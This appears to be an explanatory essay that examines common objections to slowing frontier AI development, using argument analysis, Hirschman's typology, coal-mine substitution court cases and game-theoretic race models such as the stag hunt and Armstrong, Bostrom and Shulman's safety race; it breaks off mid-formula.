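# Arguments that defeat every proposal to slow AI, and when they are valid

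## The main objections to slowing AI, and what makes an objection unanswerable

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A slowdown proposal is any plan to make frontier AI advance more slowly than these companies could manage. The mildest kind is a waiting period, in which a developer holds off for a fixed time before releasing a finished model or building on it. A compute cap limits the computing power anyone may use to train a single model. A pause stops the training of models above some level, either for a set number of months or until developers meet a safety condition. A treaty would put a cap or a ban into international law and give states a way to check on one another. People have argued about such plans in public at least since March 2023, when signatories of an open letter asked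 for a six-month pause. They were still doing so in 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published essays on pacing the frontier.

Restraint is unilateral when one developer or state holds back regardless of what the others do, and coordinated when several hold back on condition that the others do too. The same measure can be both. For example, an American law that stops every American company is coordinated among those companies but unilateral among states.

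Opponents of proposals to slow AI raise the same few objections. Each is sometimes a good reason to reject a proposal, but can also be stated so that no evidence could count against it.

### Five objections, with their premises

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. People rarely state all their premises in conversation, and the one they leave out is often doubtful.

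Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, collected the reasons that people worried about AI had given her for not trying to slow it. Most of the objections below appear there in some version. The replacement objection is the one newcomers usually meet first:

1. If we do not build this system, someone else will.
2. They will build it less carefully than we would, or put it to worse use.
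3. If we build it, we forestall them, or at least make their version matter less.
4. So the world is better off if we build it.

People who make this argument tend to leave out the third premise. Without it the argument is invalid, because a careful builder finishing first does not by itself stop a reckless one. As an example, Grace quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, "that would just mean Facebook AI Research destroyed the world a year(?) later."

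The influence objection starts from the same expectation about other builders and draws a conclusion about one's own place among them:

1. Frontier AI will arrive whether or not we take part.
2. The people who build it have a say in how safe it is, and those who abstain have next to none.
3. Our say would do more good than our work would do harm by speeding things up.
4. So we should take part.

In the version on Grace's list, safety-minded staff "can be a force for making safer choices at those companies."

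With the verification objection the subject moves from building to bargaining:

1. An agreement to slow down helps only if the parties keep it.
2. A party could break it in secret, and the others would not find out in time.
3. A party that complies while others cheat ends up worse off than with no agreement.
4. So no such agreement is worth making.

Grace, paraphrasing the blogger Scott Alexander, gives a similar but broader complaint: "coordinating anything with the whole world seems wildly tricky." The narrower argument relies heavily on what a party "could" do, but a determined party could break almost any agreement. The argument's strength depends on how much that party could do before the others noticed, and how far ahead that would put it.

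The timing objection comes in an early form and a late one. The early form:

1. A slowdown is costly, and it repays the cost only when dangerous systems are close.
2. Dangerous systems are not close.
3. So we should not slow down now.

And the late one:

1. A slowdown works only while few developers are able to build dangerous systems.
2. That time has passed.
3. So we should not slow down now.

Both arguments are valid, and each could be sound at a different date. Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, argues against building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches the smartest people at nearly everything) until people are far more confident that it is safe. But even Sharpe thinks a pause on all frontier development is "not quite warranted just yet", and suggests agreeing now on the warning signs that would justify one.

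Last comes the backfire objection:

1. A slowdown would hold back the careful developers, or the leading country, more than the rest.
2. Their lead would shrink, and with it the time they could spare for safety at the most dangerous stage.
3. That loss outweighs whatever the slowdown gains.
4. So slowing down would increase the danger it is meant to reduce.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, argued this in a comment under Sharpe's post. He wrote that without an agreement strong enough to last, "slowdown by the US tightens the international gap in AI". Another commenter, Larks, suggested three ways this could be false. The other country might gain such a large lead that it had more time to spare than anyone had before. It might feel less hurried and pause as well. Or it might slow down because it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling in the leader's chips. Shulman thought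 the first two were unlikely and saw some truth in the third, but still expected the gap to close. They disagree about quantities, and evidence about chips and copying could settle much of the disagreement.

### Grace's replies

Grace wrote that she "could go either way" on near-term measures to slow AI, but she complained that people dismissed the whole class of them without much thought. The same people made huge efforts to overcome huge difficulties in technical alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue acceptable goals.

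She answers the claim that someone always builds whatever is valuable by listing valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution. She says the US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed about 500,000 people a year. Few countries have pursued the genetic manipulation of humans, though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. Profit can also be a weak incentive even where nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mold on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to make a drug from it until 1939. These examples refute the general claim that technology cannot be stopped. They are weaker evidence against the specific claim about AI, because a government may fear that a rival's AI would give the rival power over it, and no government in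 the 1970s feared that about a strep vaccine.

Grace uses game theory to address that fear. Two players each choose to build or to pass. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone also takes ten from the other. A lone builder therefore gains nine, and if both build, each loses one. Building is better whatever the other player does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose instead that any building destroys everything, and each player loses ten as a result. A lone builder then loses eleven in total, and passing is always better. In Grace's middle case, the chance of destruction is 50%. If the other player passes, building yields an average of −1 and passing yields 0. If the other player builds, building yields an average of −6 and passing yields −10. Each player in this case does best by copying the other.

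With Grace's payoffs, a player should build whatever the other does if the chance of destruction is below 45%, never build if it is above 90%, and match the other player in between. Grace stresses that she made the numbers up, and that extinction would be far worse than losing ten times a research budget. Treating extinction as a greater loss lowers only the first threshold. If the loss is 1,000 units instead of ten, a risk of about 1% is enough to make not building the best response to a rival who doesn't build. The second threshold stays at 90%, because once the rival builds, both players face the risk anyway. So in this model, a person who thinks the danger is grave can still have reason to race, but that reason depends on the claim that the rival is certain to race.

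A spreadsheet that Grace published with the essay complicates even that. In it, each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and half of one side's safety work carries over to the other. In one setting she describes, unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival puts everything into speed. The best response is still to put everything into safety, because that takes the rival halfway to a safe system. Grace thinks the models are probably not very good, and claims only that the answer is sensitive to the inputs.

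She objects to picturing coordination as a world treaty that every party wants to break. People all over the world avoid eating sand without a treaty, because hardly anyone wants to eat it. Good information might similarly achieve much of what a treaty would, if it convinced developers that a system would kill them too. Matthew Barnett, another commenter on Sharpe's post, also observes that developers would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else, so they already bear much of the risk they create. In his view, they continue because they estimate the danger differently than their critics do. This explanation fits some developers better than others, since a lab that expects most of the profit and only its own share of the harm can agree with its critics about the odds and still go ahead.

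Grace answers the remaining objections more briefly. She argues that if the machines will not have acceptable values, the good intentions of whoever switches them on matter little, though she would "still pay a lot to be in the room to try." She also argues that a delay of a year or two gives safety researchers more time and gives politics and public opinion a chance to shift. She finds several backfire arguments plausible, including the argument for saving whatever slowing is possible for later, but thinks they could go either way. When people object that regulators do not understand AI, she replies that clumsy rules slow things down perfectly well. That reply overlooks the possibility that a clumsy rule may slow the careful developers first, as the backfire objection predicts.

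### Self-sealing and self-fulfilling

All of these exchanges assume that facts could change somebody's mind. *Understanding Arguments*, a logic textbook by Robert Fogelin and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, describes an exception, the self-sealing argument, which no possible evidence could refute. They class this fault as vacuity, because such an argument is empty whether or not its conclusion is true.

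A course handout, the University of Idaho's *Self-Sealing Arguments* (1999), lists the usual ways to make a claim unanswerable. The speaker may dismiss each counterexample as it comes, as conspiracy theorists do, or treat the objection as a symptom of something wrong with the objector. The speaker may also quietly redefine a key word, such as "enough" or "true", until the claim is true by definition. "No agreement could be verified well enough" is self-sealing if "enough" always means a little more than the proposed scheme provides. A correct theory also survives every test, as the handout points out, but it could have failed those tests.

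Zarefsky (2014) studied a real case in the public statements of John Foster Dulles, US Secretary of State from 1953 to 1959, including those on Soviet efforts to achieve disarmament. Dulles tended to credit good outcomes to his own efforts and blame bad ones on factors beyond his control. An advocate with that habit can reinterpret any apparent challenge as support, and Zarefsky concludes that the habit makes changing course very difficult.

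A self-fulfilling premise looks similar but works differently. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton defined such a prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His example is an imaginary solvent bank in 1932. A rumor spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin it.

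One person in that queue believes that the bank is about to fail. On Wednesday morning this is false, and an auditor with the books could show it. By the afternoon it is true, and anyone who withdraws money because of it is reasoning soundly. Another person believes that the directors are hiding losses. To this person, the bank closing its doors would prove it, paying everyone in full would be a show put on by the directors, and balanced books would have been falsified. The first belief became true and gives a depositor important information about this bank, whereas the second would fit any bank on any day and so gives nobody a reason to leave one bank for another.

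Merton applied the idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy to war. Two nations believe that war between them is inevitable, each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation helps to bring about the war. Afterwards, he noted, the prophet will cite events as proof of having been right. We can test such a belief by looking at places where people did not act on it. White unionists of his day excluded Black workers because they saw them as strikebreakers. In industries where unions had admitted them, Merton reported, Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared, so the exclusion had been causing the strikebreaking that unionists used to justify it. He also mentions the reverse case, a prophecy that defeats itself because people heed it. This is a problem for advocates of a slowdown, because a warning that prevents a disaster looks foolish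 afterwards.

### Hirschman's three forms, and the reformers' own

Objections to slowing AI are versions of older arguments against reform. In his 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, the economist Albert Hirschman identified three arguments that have recurred since the French Revolution, which he restated in The American Prospect. Futility is the claim that the reform will change nothing. Perversity is the claim that it will produce the opposite of the intended effect. Jeopardy is the claim that it will endanger something already won.

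The backfire objection closely matches perversity. The influence objection is a form of jeopardy, since careful people risk losing influence they already have. The verification objection is mainly futility. The replacement objection begins as futility (someone builds it anyway) and becomes perversity when it adds that the replacement would be worse. The timing objection fits least well, because "too late" is futility but "too early" is often a plain claim about downsides and dates. The scheme also shows that a critic who claims both that a slowdown would change nothing and that it would hand victory to a rival has to choose between the two claims.

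Recognizing the form of an argument does not refute it, and Hirschman advised reformers to take all three seriously, but he also asked for proportion. When American officials considered docking absent fathers' wages for child support, someone circulated a long memorandum of everything that might go wrong, from fathers taking off-the-book jobs to fathers assuming new identities. Hirschman observed that one can learn very little from imagining such reactions about how common they will be. An objection that slowing AI would backfire likewise needs an estimate of how likely that is, as well as an account of how it could happen.

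Hirschman argues that reformers have matching habits. They claim that disaster is imminent and action is imperative whatever its consequences, that history is on their side, or that their reform conflicts with nothing else of value. The first is easy to find among advocates of a pause. Holly Elmore, a founder of the campaign group PauseAI, wrote under Sharpe's post that the best course is to slam on the brakes, and "we can worry about benefits after." Hirschman thought this was the habit reformers could most easily give up, but he was writing about disasters he considered imaginary, and it is disputed whether the danger from AI is imaginary.

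### Four questions to put to an objection

1. What would its holder accept as evidence against it?
2. Does acting on it make its premise true?
3. Does it reach the same conclusion from opposite facts?
4. Would it have ruled out agreements that worked?

The direct test for a self-sealing argument is whether the person making it can say what evidence would count against it. Someone who thinks it is too early to slow down should be able to name the sign that would make it time, as Sharpe proposes to do in advance. Someone who thinks disaster is near should be able to say what a few uneventful years would show.

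Answering "yes" to the second question does not refute the objection, as the depositor in the afternoon queue shows, but it does identify who could change the premise. Elmore argues that people who treat a moratorium as unrealistic "make that more true". One commentator's pessimism probably has very little effect on whether a moratorium is realistic, but a superpower's announcement that it will race has a large one.

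A critic fails the third question by treating a rival's speeding up as proof that we must race, and its offer to stop as proof that it is behind and stalling. Reaching the same conclusion in both cases can still be legitimate. In the first of Grace's games, building is the better choice whether the other player builds or passes, and a player who concludes this has worked out each case separately, from payoffs that anyone can dispute.

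The fourth applies most strongly to verification. A rule against signing any agreement that a party could conceivably break would have excluded nuclear non-proliferation, which Grace counts among the world's impressive feats of coordination. A critic may answer that AI training is easier to hide than uranium enrichment. That may be right, and inspectors and engineers can examine the claim.

### Answering a different proposal

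Many of these arguments mistakenly treat a proposal for coordinated restraint as one for unilateral restraint. For example, when someone proposes that two rivals stop on condition that both do, an objector replies, "If we stop, they will win." That may be true if one side stops alone, but the proposal requires both to stop.

A reader could easily make this mistake with Yudkowsky's remark about Facebook, which concerned two companies backing off while a third carried on. Sharpe lists Yudkowsky among those who want all frontier development to pause, and the two views are consistent. Grace traces part of the trouble to the word "we", which lets a speaker plan for the United States and forget that anyone else can act. She points out that if America would slow down were it not for China, then China is in an excellent position, because it could propose a mutual slowdown and America would accept.

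In a comment under Sharpe's post, Shulman supports an agreement between states but opposes a pause by the United States alone, just as he favors negotiated cuts in nuclear arsenals but would not have NATO immediately scrap its own weapons. Advocates of a pause can also confuse the two. "Pause NOW", the message Elmore prefers, does not specify who should pause, so a listener persuaded by the case for a treaty may end up backing a national halt that the case does not support. Shulman warns against such intermediate goals when they make a global deal only slightly more likely and would do serious harm if the deal never came.

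The worry about slowing down unilaterally legitimately applies to a coordinated proposal only if a rival could cheat undetected, because the party that kept its word would then be slowing down alone. This is the verification objection, and anyone who makes it has to defend claims about how much a rival could hide, for how long, and what it would gain by the time the others found out.

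## When "someone else will build it" is a good reason

When a developer builds a dangerous system because a worse developer otherwise would, it is claiming to lower the total risk. Whether that is true depends on four quantities. Let *a* be the chance that the developer's own system causes a catastrophe, and *b* the chance that a rival's system would. Substitution, *s*, is the chance that the rival builds if the developer does not. Displacement, *d*, is the fraction of *s* that the developer removes by building.

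### The condition

If the developer abstains, a catastrophe can come only from the rival, who builds with chance *s*. The total risk is then

s × b

If the developer builds, it adds its own risk, *a*. The rival may build anyway, though the chance has fallen to s × (1 − d). As long as both risks are small, the total is close to their sum:

a + s × (1 − d) × b

Building lowers the total risk only if this sum is smaller than s × b, which is the same as saying that

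s × d × b > a

Suppose the developer's system carries a 10% risk and the rival's would carry 15%. Then s × d has to exceed 10/15, or two thirds. A developer who is 90% sure that the rival would build still needs *d* to be above about 0.74, so its own building has to remove roughly three quarters of the chance that the rival builds. If it removes only half, the risk is 13.5% when the developer abstains and 16.75% when it builds. If it removes four fifths, building brings the risk down to 12.7%. (Adding the two risks counts twice the cases in which both systems fail. Without that shortcut the threshold for *d* is about 0.71.)

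People tend to leave the displacement premise out of the replacement objection. The omission matters because evidence for a high *s* is often evidence for a low *d*. If six well-funded companies are working on the same kind of system, one of the others will almost certainly go ahead whether or not you stop.

How much a developer can displace depends on the kind of race it is in. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, note that AI may have no finishing line, so companies keep competing to stay ahead. A leader in such a race has no obvious way to stop the others. The leader's research may even help later companies, and if this makes them more likely to build, *d* is negative. The case for a high *d* is that one company might make a sudden leap that puts it years ahead and lets it undermine its competitors, a possibility Askell and her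 co-authors also consider. Founders who start an AI company to displace a worse one are betting on something like this, or on a subtler influence over how rivals behave.

The condition also requires the rival to be more dangerous. Since s × d cannot exceed 1, no amount of substitution or displacement can satisfy the condition if *b* is no larger than *a*. Two developers can each build because they believe the other is the reckless one, but at most one of them is right. The formula also omits the value of delay. If the rival would finish a year later, as in Yudkowsky's remark about Facebook, abstaining allows another year of safety research, which might lower *b*.

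### George's job

In a famous thought experiment from "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), Bernard Williams stipulated that someone else would do the work if the objector refused. George has just finished a PhD in chemistry and has poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. If he refuses, the post will go to another young chemist, who has no such scruples and will probably push the research harder.

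Here *s* is 1, because the other man will certainly take the job if George does not. The value of *d* is also 1, because there is only one job, so George keeps the other man out by taking it. The other man's zeal makes *b* larger than *a*. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total effect on everyone's well-being, would tell George to accept.

Williams objected that utilitarians find this answer obvious. Their theory leaves no room for the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. Hauptli (2013), in *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams' "Against Utilitarianism"*, traces the disagreement to what Williams called negative responsibility, the view that if I know a worse outcome will follow when I hold back, I am responsible for that outcome. Williams thought that a person who accepted this without limit would have to drop any conviction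 whenever other people's plans changed which action would have the best outcome. George's opposition to chemical weapons is part of who he is, and Williams called it an attack on his integrity to treat that opposition as just one more item in the calculation.

Jonathan Glover gives the best reply in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He argued that people who refuse in order to keep their own hands clean may leave others worse off. He also doubted that setting a moral feeling aside destroys anyone's integrity. Someone revolted by animal experiments may consider their value to medicine, decide that the first reaction was exaggerated, and remain the same person.

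But Glover did not excuse the weapons scientist. Even if someone else would do the work, accepting the job could still have worse total consequences than refusing it. A scientist who refuses can look for useful research instead, which the other candidates are less likely to do because they are probably not choosing on moral grounds. Refusing on principle may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues. It also leaves the scientist free to campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. Some of these effects reinforce themselves, in what Glover called spirals. For example, when people stop buying a currency, confidence in it falls, and still more people stop buying it.

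Williams had already criticized appeals to remote effects. Some are so implausible, he wrote, that people would scarcely accept them if they did not help to deliver the respectable answer. George's decision is hardly public, and other chemists have probably made up their minds. Glover conceded that for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects, the side effects could favor taking the job.

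A frontier AI developer is much more prominent than George. Rivals, investors and governments notice what it does, and some of them respond, so side effects that are negligible in his case could change *s* itself. Williams's own argument is harder to apply here. An engineer deciding whether to join a developer may well have the kind of convictions Williams had in mind, but it isn't clear what integrity would mean for a company or a state.

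Glover also addressed the weaker excuse that one's own contribution is too small to matter, which a developer could use even if it stopped claiming that someone else would do the same work. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, troubled by conscience, each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's plate. No villager could notice the loss of any one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concluded that where harm is a matter of degree, each contributor is responsible for a share of it. He treated elections differently, because a vote that does not tip the result does not change who wins. Speeding up a whole field looks more like the bandits' case than like an election.

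### Coal that another mine would supply

Courts have had to judge the same claim about coal. Defenders of a proposed mine argue that if the government refuses permission, other mines will supply the coal and the climate will be no better off. The share of the proposed mine's coal that other mines would supply corresponds to s × d. If the mine opened, it would displace that same amount of coal from other mines.

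The US Bureau of Land Management approved four coal leases on federal land in Wyoming. The leases extended the lives of two mines that together produced about a fifth of American coal, and burning the coal would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. The Bureau reported that refusing the leases would make no appreciable difference to national emissions, since other mines would supply the coal instead.

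In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit rejected this assumption of perfect substitution. The Bureau had produced no data to show that other mines could make up 230 million tons of coal a year, or at what price. The judges also called the assumption irrational, because when coal gets scarcer, its price rises and power companies switch to other fuels. A government forecast the Bureau relied on included a scenario in which coal cost 52% more in 2030 than in the main projection, and the country burned 16% less of it.

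Other mines might well have replaced nine tenths of the coal, and the court did not find that most of it would have stayed in the ground. But even with that much replacement, the leases would have added about 38 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, at similar emissions per ton. The Bureau had assumed they would make no real difference. The judges left the leases in force and told the Bureau to revise its analysis.

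A Queensland case had gone the other way a year earlier. In *Court of Appeal dismisses appeal against Alpha coal mine project*, Klapper and Rayner describe a mine that would sell coal to power stations overseas. Experts told the state's Land Court that such coal was cheap and plentiful, so the power stations would burn the same amount with or without the mine. The Land Court accepted this. In 2016 the Queensland Court of Appeal dismissed an environmental group's challenge to the decision, holding that the evidence allowed the Land Court to conclude that the mine's effect on emissions would be negligible.

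In *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning* (2019), the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales refused consent for a new open-cut coal mine. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Wrong place, wrong time* (2019), Chief Judge Preston's review of the latest expert evidence let him dismiss the "market substitution" defense. But *After the (coal) dust settles* (Thomas, Bateman and Reid, 2019) identifies the mine's social and visual impacts as the more substantive reason for refusal.

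The decisions conflict less than they seem to. In Queensland an expert had testified to full replacement, whereas in the American case the agency had merely asserted it. The judges were also answering different questions. The Queensland Court of Appeal had to decide whether a lower court could properly have reached its finding, while the Tenth Circuit had to decide whether an agency had based its reasoning on evidence. The barrister Josie Walker explains in *What will and won't change as a result of this decision* (2019) that Preston was deciding on the merits whether the mine should go ahead, so he could weigh the evidence for himself.

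Queensland's Land Court reached a different result in 2022, on different evidence. The company Waratah argued that customers who couldn't buy its coal would burn lower-quality coal and emit more. Mondaq's *Qld Land Court recommends refusal of thermal coal mine on climate change* reports that the court rejected this argument because, although the mine might displace other coal, that coal would most likely have similar emissions. In the terms used above, *b* was about equal to *a*, so even complete replacement would make the mine harmless at best.

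An AI developer that points only to rising demand and many competitors argues much as the Bureau did. To match the evidence in the Queensland case that succeeded, it would have to show who else would build the system, how soon, and how much more dangerously, and how much of that added danger its own work prevents. Nobody has price data for frontier AI that would make this as easy to estimate as it is for coal, so an honest estimate will have wide margins of error.

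### Two games

Coal companies respond to prices and usually don't care why another mine stayed shut, but AI developers and governments watch one another and try to guess what the others will do. A rival may build partly because it expects you to, so you can't look up *s* as a fixed number before deciding.

In a prisoner's dilemma, like the first of Grace's games, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both slowed down than if both raced. Each cell in the table gives your payoff first and your rival's second. The numbers are invented.

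| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You slow | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| You race | 12, 0 | 4, 4 |

If the rival slows, racing gives you 12 and slowing gives you 10. If the rival races, racing gives you 4 and slowing gives you 0. Racing is better for you in both cases, and the same is true for the rival, so you each end up with 4 when you could have had 10 if you had both slowed.

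If only the payoff for racing alone changes, from 12 to 7, the game becomes a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You slow | 10, 10 | 0, 7 |
| You race | 7, 0 | 4, 4 |

Racing is still the best reply to a rival who races, but slowing is now the best reply to one who slows. Let *p* be the chance that the rival slows. Slowing gives you 10p on average, and racing gives you 7p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 3p. Slowing is better when 7p is more than 4, so *p* must be above 4/7, or about 57%. In the prisoner's dilemma, slowing would be better only if 2p were more than 4, which is impossible because *p* can't be more than 1.

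The objection that someone else will build it works differently in a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, so the forecast that the rival will race is irrelevant. Anyone making the objection has to defend the claim that beating a restrained rival is worth more than mutual restraint. In a stag hunt, slowing is the better choice if the rival is likely enough to slow too, so the forecast matters. It can also be self-fulfilling, like the rumor of insolvency that ruins a sound bank in Merton's example. If each side sees a 40% chance that the other will slow, and those odds are too low to justify slowing, both race, and each then has evidence that its forecast was right.

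Which game AI resembles depends largely on how safe it is to win, as in Grace's model. With the payoffs above, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once a lone racer has more than a one-in-six chance of losing control of its system and ending up with nothing. Two governments that agree about all of AI's military advantages could therefore be playing different games because they disagree about the risk of an accident.

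### Racing and being in a race

Developers moving as fast as they can and calling it a race doesn't prove that they are in one, though people often argue that it does. Many people may be building AI very fast when going fast is not the best move even for a selfish player. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares this to a group of chess champions playing ferociously in a room where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but they are not in a chess tournament, and any of them who want a prize have chosen a bad strategy. The paper also describes cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates because rival cities are doing it, when nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

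She thinks the distinction matters because people use the race to justify imposing grave risks on everyone else, and to justify giving up on coordination, assuming that the other side's incentives will keep it from changing course. Both justifications depend on the incentives forming a race, which can't be proved just by showing that people are racing.

In TIME in 2023, Grace questioned whether AI development is an arms race. In a classic arms race one side can get ahead and win, but with AI the winner may be the AI itself. The incentive to race could also depend on how much safer a slower pace would be, how far one party's safety work protects everyone, and whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster. She also pointed out that a race can be real for the people in it without mattering to the rest of us. Investors may care a great deal whether Meta beats Microsoft, but the result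 may hardly matter to anyone else.

The stag hunt shows a limit to her argument. If you slow down while a rival races, you get nothing, even if the rival is racing by mistake. So showing that a rival has misread its own interests is no reason to expect it to slow down soon. But a mistaken rival might change course after seeing good evidence, whereas one in a true prisoner's dilemma will race until something changes the payoffs. A rival's behavior is also some evidence of what the payoffs are. People who have staked fortunes on going fast may know something about the rewards, though they are more likely to know what they would gain themselves than what everyone would.

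### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues asked what would make AI companies more willing to cooperate, meaning that each keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety on the understanding that the others will too. This is narrower than a slowdown, because companies could do it and still compete hard, but it has the same structure wherever safety takes time.

They identify five conditions. One is high trust, which means that each side thinks the other is likely to cooperate (a high *p* in the games above). The other four concern the payoffs, and each lowers the level of trust that cooperation requires. The table shows how the 57% threshold in the stag hunt changes when one payoff moves by two points.

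| Condition | Change in payoff | Slowing pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside: restraint by both sides is worth more | Both slow: 10 to 12 | 44% |
| Low exposure: slowing alone costs less | Slow alone: 0 to 2 | 40% |
| Low advantage: racing alone gains less | Race alone: 7 to 5 | 44% |
| Shared downside: a race is worse for everyone | Both race: 4 to 2 | 40% |

A policy can change any of these. Liability law and safety regulation reduce what a company gains by cutting corners when others don't. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market quickly, yet they have not raced to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have made such companies bear more of the cost of their failures. Cooperation is harder when the leaders are closely matched, because a small lapse by one can put it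 ahead.

For much of the paper, they assume that companies care only about profit, which is convenient and serves as a worst case. They do not believe this, however, and they also warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling, because a company that thinks its competitors care only about profit will set *p* low and act accordingly.

Their model, like the games above, has only two moves. In reality, developers choose how much safety to give up for speed, and some models allow this. A company can also neglect safety unintentionally, or be unsure whether another has broken an agreement.

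### Repetition and conditional offers

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the only sensible outcome is that both sides race, but rivals who meet repeatedly can punish each other. Suppose each side slows down until the other races, then races for ever. If both keep to this rule, each gets 10 in every round. A side that cheats gets 12 once and 4 in every later round. Keeping to the rule is at least as good as cheating whenever the chance of another round is at least one in four.

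If that chance is one half, two players who both follow the rule can expect totals of 20 each over the whole game. A player who always races against a rule-follower gets 16, and the rule-follower gets 4. Two who always race get 8 each. Racing is now the best reply only to a player who always races, which makes the game a stag hunt. Askell and colleagues make the same point about repeated play in general, so they think one-round models are probably too pessimistic. They add that some forgiveness is useful, because otherwise one misunderstanding can set off permanent retaliation.

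The result holds only if later rounds matter. If AI progress were so fast that one burst of racing could settle the contest, the game would be closer to a single round, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge, and the threat of later punishment would deter nobody.

A conditional offer can work even in a single round. Each side can sign a promise to slow down that takes effect only if both sign. If both sign, each gets 10. If either refuses, both race and each gets 4. Even with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, signing never leaves a side worse off than refusing, because neither side can end up slowing down alone.

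All this assumes that each side can see what the other is doing. In the repeated game, a side that can cheat for one round before anyone notices gains by doing so only if the chance of another round is below 25%. That threshold rises to 50% if cheating can go unnoticed for two rounds, and to about 63% for three. The longer a secret project can run before the other side finds out, the more each side must value the future for the agreement to hold.

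## Models of a race in which speed costs safety

In the two games above, a developer can only race or slow down. Real developers choose how many precautions to skip, and each one they skip makes them slightly faster and their system slightly more dangerous. Researchers have modeled races with this choice since at least 2013. Their results are relevant to whether a developer can be careful without falling too far behind, and most objections to slowing AI depend on an assumed answer to that question.

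### Skimping on safety to finish first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and some maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions cost speed, so

score = capability − safety

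and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's AI matters. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI works 80% of the time and causes a disaster 20% of the time.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At enmity 0, a team does not care who wins, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If µ is 0.5, the weakest possible team can beat a fully careful one by dropping all its precautions. If µ is 10, dropping them rarely changes who wins.

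Armstrong and colleagues predict what the teams will do by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. They suggest that teams might reach it gradually, with each team cutting its precautions in response to cuts by the others.

Suppose two teams have enmity *e* = 1 and µ = 1.5, and neither knows any team's capability, even its own. Both start with full precautions, so each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 wins about 0.67 percentage points more often, but it also adds a 1% risk of disaster in the half of races it would have won anyway, a loss of 0.5 points. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams cut safety. As safety falls, winning is worth less because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. At a safety level of 0.75, the gain has shrunk to 0.5 points and equals the loss, so the teams stop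 cutting, with a 25% chance of disaster. With *n* teams, they stop at a safety level of µ divided by *e* × *n*, or at full safety if that is more than 1.

When both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.9 and the enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.4, its score would be 0.8, and the weaker team could beat it with safety just under 0.1. The weaker team would do so, since even a small chance of a working AI is better than nothing. The leader therefore drops to 0.3, where the weaker team could only tie, and only by taking no precautions. The leader wins, with a 70% chance of causing a disaster. At enmity 0.5, the leader could stay at 0.6, because the weaker team would no longer gain by taking the risks needed to win.

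The table shows the chance of disaster averaged over the teams' possible capabilities, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas at µ = 1.5.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Reducing enmity never makes the race more dangerous, but adding teams usually does. The exception can arise when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then cut corners on safety, and the winner of a large field is unlikely to be weak. If µ is high enough, adding teams therefore lowers the risk. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers it from 3% to about 1.3%.

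Surprisingly, the race in this model is always safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. When enmity between teams is high, it is usually most dangerous when they know everyone's. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only when every team is weak. When all capabilities are public, the winner is reckless whenever the runner-up is close behind, even if both are strong.

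### Luck, and what rivals learn about each other

In Armstrong's model the highest score always wins, even by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced that rule with one that leaves room for luck. Between two states, the chance that the one with the higher score wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead in score))

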